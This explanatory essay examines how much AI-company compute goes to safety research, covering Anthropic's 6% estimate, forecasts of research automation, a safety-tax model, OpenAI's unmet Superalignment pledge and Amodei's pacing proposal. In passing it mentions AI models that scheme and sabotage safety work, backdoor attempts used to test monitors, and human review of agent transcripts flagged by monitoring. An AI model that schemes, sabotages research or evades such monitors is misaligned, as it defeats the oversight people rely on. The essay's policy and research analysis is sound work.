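Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute from July 13 to 20, 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) adds that AI-driven research and development used about 12%. Other leading companies do not appear to publish a comparable number.

Six percent of Anthropic's research compute is a lot of money. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If research took 60% of that, which is one estimate of its share in 2025, safety's 6% would cost about $360 million a quarter, or $1.4 billion a year. Safety nonprofits were spending about $1 billion a year on all their work. On these figures, Anthropic's other research would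 use more than $5 billion of compute a quarter.

The 6% covers a single week and relies on labels Gan describes as best-effort. It is also a poor measure of effort. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models.

### Why safety might gain more from cheap AI labor

If a company keeps safety's share of compute constant, AI labor for safety grows as fast as AI labor for capabilities. Some researchers expect safety to benefit more from the added labor, because it has a greater shortage of people and needs less compute for experiments.

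Under Greenblatt's rule of thumb, research speed grows with labor to the power of 0.55. With ten times the labor and the same chips for experiments, capabilities research would go about 3.5 times as fast. If safety research depends less on experiments, its exponent might be 0.8, and the same increase in labor would make it about 6.3 times as fast.

Safety research is mainly short of experienced people, and agents add many hours of a different kind of labor. If a safety team can check only enough of the agents' output to triple its useful labor, its research goes 2.4 times as fast and falls behind capabilities research. In this example, the team has to turn the tenfold increase into at least a fivefold increase in useful labor to keep up.

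The claim that safety work needs experiments less is harder to establish, because the need varies by method. Theoretical work needs almost no chips, but chips made up most of the cost of Chen and colleagues' week-long searches on larger models. A 6% share also doesn't prove that safety needs little compute, since a team whose requests are refused uses little too.

Falling behind matters even when both fields speed up. If capabilities research goes ten times as fast and safety research five times as fast, each new model gets half as much safety work as before.

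### A forecast that capabilities will speed up first

Contrary to the optimists, a 2026 forecast predicted that most areas of capabilities research would become ten times as fast as they are now before most areas of safety research did. The forecaster compared five areas of each kind, scoring them from 1 to 10 on seven factors that make research easier to speed up with AI. The scores combined the forecaster's own judgments, made after skimming papers and AI-written reports, with ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The forecaster's judgments made up five-eighths of the weight, and the three models' ratings together made up the rest.

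Capabilities areas averaged 6.45 and safety areas 5.21. The published scores also show how much each factor contributed to the gap of 1.24:

| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | +1.18 |
| Limited by labor more than compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.05 |
| Routine engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 | +0.38 |
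| Low risk of sabotage by scheming AIs | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 | +0.34 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 | +0.30 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | +0.08 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | +0.01 |

The forecaster therefore accepts the optimists' claim about labor and gives it nearly as much influence as the difference in feedback. Doubling the weight on labor would shrink the gap to about 0.14, and making feedback in safety research as clear as it is in capabilities research would shrink it to 0.06. The forecaster spent about a week on the project and warned that the result was sensitive to the weights.

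The individual scores also overlap a good deal, which the averages don't show. Work on making training more efficient scored 7.09, and alignment theory scored only 4.04. But improving pretraining algorithms needs so much compute that it scored lower than tests for dangerous capabilities, methods for controlling untrustworthy AIs, and interpretability (the study of models' internal workings).

One critic thought the forecast misjudged the effect of task length. Once models can do most tasks that take a week, testing whether a new model is better may take weeks, which would slow capabilities research. The exceptions are efficiency work, where the model's ability stays the same, and pretraining, where researchers can measure how well a model predicts text. Much safety research, by contrast, uses substitutes for the real danger that researchers can study in minutes or hours. The same critic objected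 to treating scheming as an average risk. AIs may turn out to scheme or not, so the forecast should allow for two quite different futures. The forecaster agreed that a better forecast would do so, but replied that removing the scheming factor would not change the conclusion.

Another commenter pointed out that some research benefits from large amounts of mediocre work. For example, a thousand clumsy attempts to insert a backdoor are useful for testing a monitor, but mediocre ideas for pretraining are nearly worthless even in large numbers. The forecaster accepted this as an additional factor and thought it would favor some safety areas.

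In the August alignment experiments, agents made quick progress once people had assembled benchmarks, which supports the forecast's emphasis on feedback. A company that wants safety to keep pace should therefore probably invest early in metrics that are hard to game.

### When cheaper compute makes AI less safe

Competition also affects how companies divide their compute between performance and safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models this choice for companies racing to build an AI system. Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, uses "safety tax" to mean the performance a company gives up when it spends on safety.

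A company that puts compute *X*ₚ into performance and *X*ₛ into safety achieves:

performance: *p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^β

safety: *s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^α × *p*^(−θ)

*A* and *B* measure how productive the company is. If safety compute rises by 1%, safety rises by about α%, and if performance compute rises by 1%, performance rises by about β%. The exponent θ (theta) describes how much harder it is to make a better system safe. When performance rises by 1%, safety falls by about θ% unless the company puts more compute into safety. A company's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance. Safety, *s*, is the odds that the company does not cause a disaster, so *s* = 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one.

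Among identical competitors, cheaper compute raises safety only if:

θ < α/β

Suppose each company buys *c* times as much compute and keeps the same split between safety and performance. The extra safety compute multiplies *s* by *c*^α, while the gain in performance multiplies it by *c*^(−θβ), so *s* rises only when α is larger than θβ.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the dividing line is θ = 1, and compute becomes cheap enough for each company to use four times as much. A company starts with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster:

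| How fast safety gets harder | Change in the odds | Chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.5 | × 1.41 | 92.7% |
| θ = 1.5 | × 0.71 | 86.4% |

In the second case, the companies spend four times as much on safety and are less safe.

Automating safety work raises α. When people did nearly all of this work, extra compute did little to improve safety. If α is 0.1 and β is 0.5, cheaper compute reduces safety for any θ above 0.2. If agents raise α to 0.5 and β stays the same, cheaper compute improves safety for any θ up to 1. But agents also speed up capabilities research, which raises β, so the benefit depends on which exponent rises more. Nobody has measured α, β or θ for today's companies. The model also has compute as its only input, so it leaves out the people who check the results.

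Jensen and colleagues find that a modest subsidy for one company can reduce safety by encouraging its rival to cut corners. A subsidy large enough to put the rival out of contention makes a disaster very unlikely, because the winner can then concentrate on safety. Jensen concludes in a summary that changing the price of compute is not an especially promising policy, and that a discount for companies that pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

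### What became of OpenAI's 20%

Companies can also reserve compute for safety. In 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI much smarter than people, and pledged it 20% of the compute the company had secured so far, over four years. Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI never kept this promise and that the company's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though the team was using far less than 20%. Tech Brew, summarizing a New Yorker investigation, put the team's actual share at 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI has maintained that it upheld the commitment, though people inside and outside the company had understood the compute to be for that team. OpenAI disbanded the team within a year, after the team's leaders resigned.

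According to Quartz, one of Fortune's sources said that OpenAI never settled whether the pledge meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year. The pledge was also for a fixed amount, because it referred to compute already secured. If OpenAI's compute tripled every year, as its spending on compute roughly has, 20% of the 2023 stock would be under 7% of the total after one year and under 1% after three. To keep pace, a reserve has to be a share of current compute, with newer chips counted at their greater speed.

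Someone also has to verify that companies meet their quotas for safety compute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log and classify every job their chips run, publish the totals perhaps every two weeks, and let an outside auditor check them. They would count any job that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety, because otherwise a company could meet its quota by relabeling capabilities work as safety work. Making a model follow instructions more reliably, for instance, is useful for both.

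Dean and Larsen think additional safeguards could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat. That is accurate enough to verify a large slowdown, such as cutting capabilities research from 66% of compute to 20%, but not to check a safety reserve of Anthropic's present size, because a company could cut the entire reserve without exceeding the margin of error.

### Who gives up the chips

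If safety gets more compute, either customers or capabilities research must get less. Gan's model compares these two options over an imagined 18 months in which AI advances from automating programming to outperforming top experts. At the start, capabilities research has 50% of compute, customers have 45% and safety has 5%. The starting chance of catastrophe is 75%, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

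Raising safety's share of compute to about 15% by taking compute from customers lowers that chance to 58%. Diverting the same total amount mostly at the beginning lowers it to 51%, because knowledge gained early protects against everything that follows. These results depend on the model's assumption that doubling safety compute speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

Taking the chips from capabilities research gives safety more time but delays better models for everyone. Halving research's share delays the end of the period by about four months. In the main version of the model, research should give up the chips if its share is above 64%, and customers should give them up if it is below. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that the chips should come from research.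 But the 73% includes free users and the company's internal use, so research's true share could be below 64%.

Outside testing could give a company a commercial reason to spend compute on safety. If a model can't go on sale until evaluators accept the safety evidence, spending compute on that evidence brings in revenue sooner. This resembles the conditional discount in Jensen's summary. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies joined in September 2026, calls for independent audits but, as Gan notes, sets no amount of compute for safety. Testing creates this incentive only if failing has consequences. Outsiders also need to see the evidence, but Anthropic redacted parts of METR's October assessment, saying this protected details that could speed up other developers.

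### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow capabilities down directly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough and that prevention also needs time to keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed principles for legislation, including risk assessments, audits, evaluators based inside companies, and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Under the speed limit, a company that trained a much stronger model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

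Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026).

Researchers keep working with the previous model during a waiting period, which limits how much the wait slows progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days wholly inadequate. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considers the proposal a step in the right direction but thinks that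 making the risk very small would take many years and therefore require an agreement with China.

The wait could still shift the balance toward safety. Anthropic's commitment, as Häggström quotes it, rules out only research that aims to make future models more capable, so safety teams could use the new model while capabilities teams used the old one. The 2026 forecaster had suggested a similar head start of a month for safety. But if the previous model is nearly as good, as Gould and Bostock assume, the head start would help safety research little, since the wait would barely hold capabilities research back.

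### How much checking fits into the wait

Agents can work around the clock, and a company can run more of them. A person has about 340 working hours in 60 days. The table assumes 1,000 agents, 50 reviewers, and a cycle of testing a model, repairing it and testing it again that takes 21 days, of which agents and training runs take 12 and people's decisions take nine:

| | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
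|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | 336,000 | 1.4 million | 2.2 million |
| Reviewer-hours | 4,000 | 17,000 | 26,000 |
| Complete 21-day cycles | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Complete cycles if the automated part takes one day | 1 | 6 | 9 |

At one hour of review for every 50 agent-hours, the 1,000 agents would need 84 reviewers, so the 50 in the example could supervise only about 600 agents. Allowing more time would not raise that number, because the agents would also produce more work to review. Speeding up the automated part of each cycle helps a great deal at first, but the nine days of human decisions limit the gain. Even if the agents finished instantly, no more than six complete cycles would fit into 60 days.

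Adding reviewers speeds up only work that people can divide. The 300 human hours in the earlier audit would take four people most of a 14-day wait. Deciding what a surprising result means, and whether to trust the repair, is harder to split. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, longer than the shortest legal wait Amodei proposes, although that assessment covered a broader subject than one model.

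Companies already leave most transcript reading to AI. IT之家 reports that each week, Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents flags about 100,000 transcripts for further checks, and people review roughly the 50 most urgent. At that rate, people would review about 430 of some 860,000 flagged transcripts during a 60-day wait. Reading all of them at ten minutes each would take more than 400 full-time reviewers.

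More checking would fit into the wait if people did some of their part beforehand. They could write threat models, agree on what would count as failure, and check the benchmarks while the company was still training the model. If this cut the remaining human work from 300 hours to 50, one expert could finish an audit even within 14 days. The time saved would matter most for judging behavior that nobody had planned for, which people can't start doing until the model exists.
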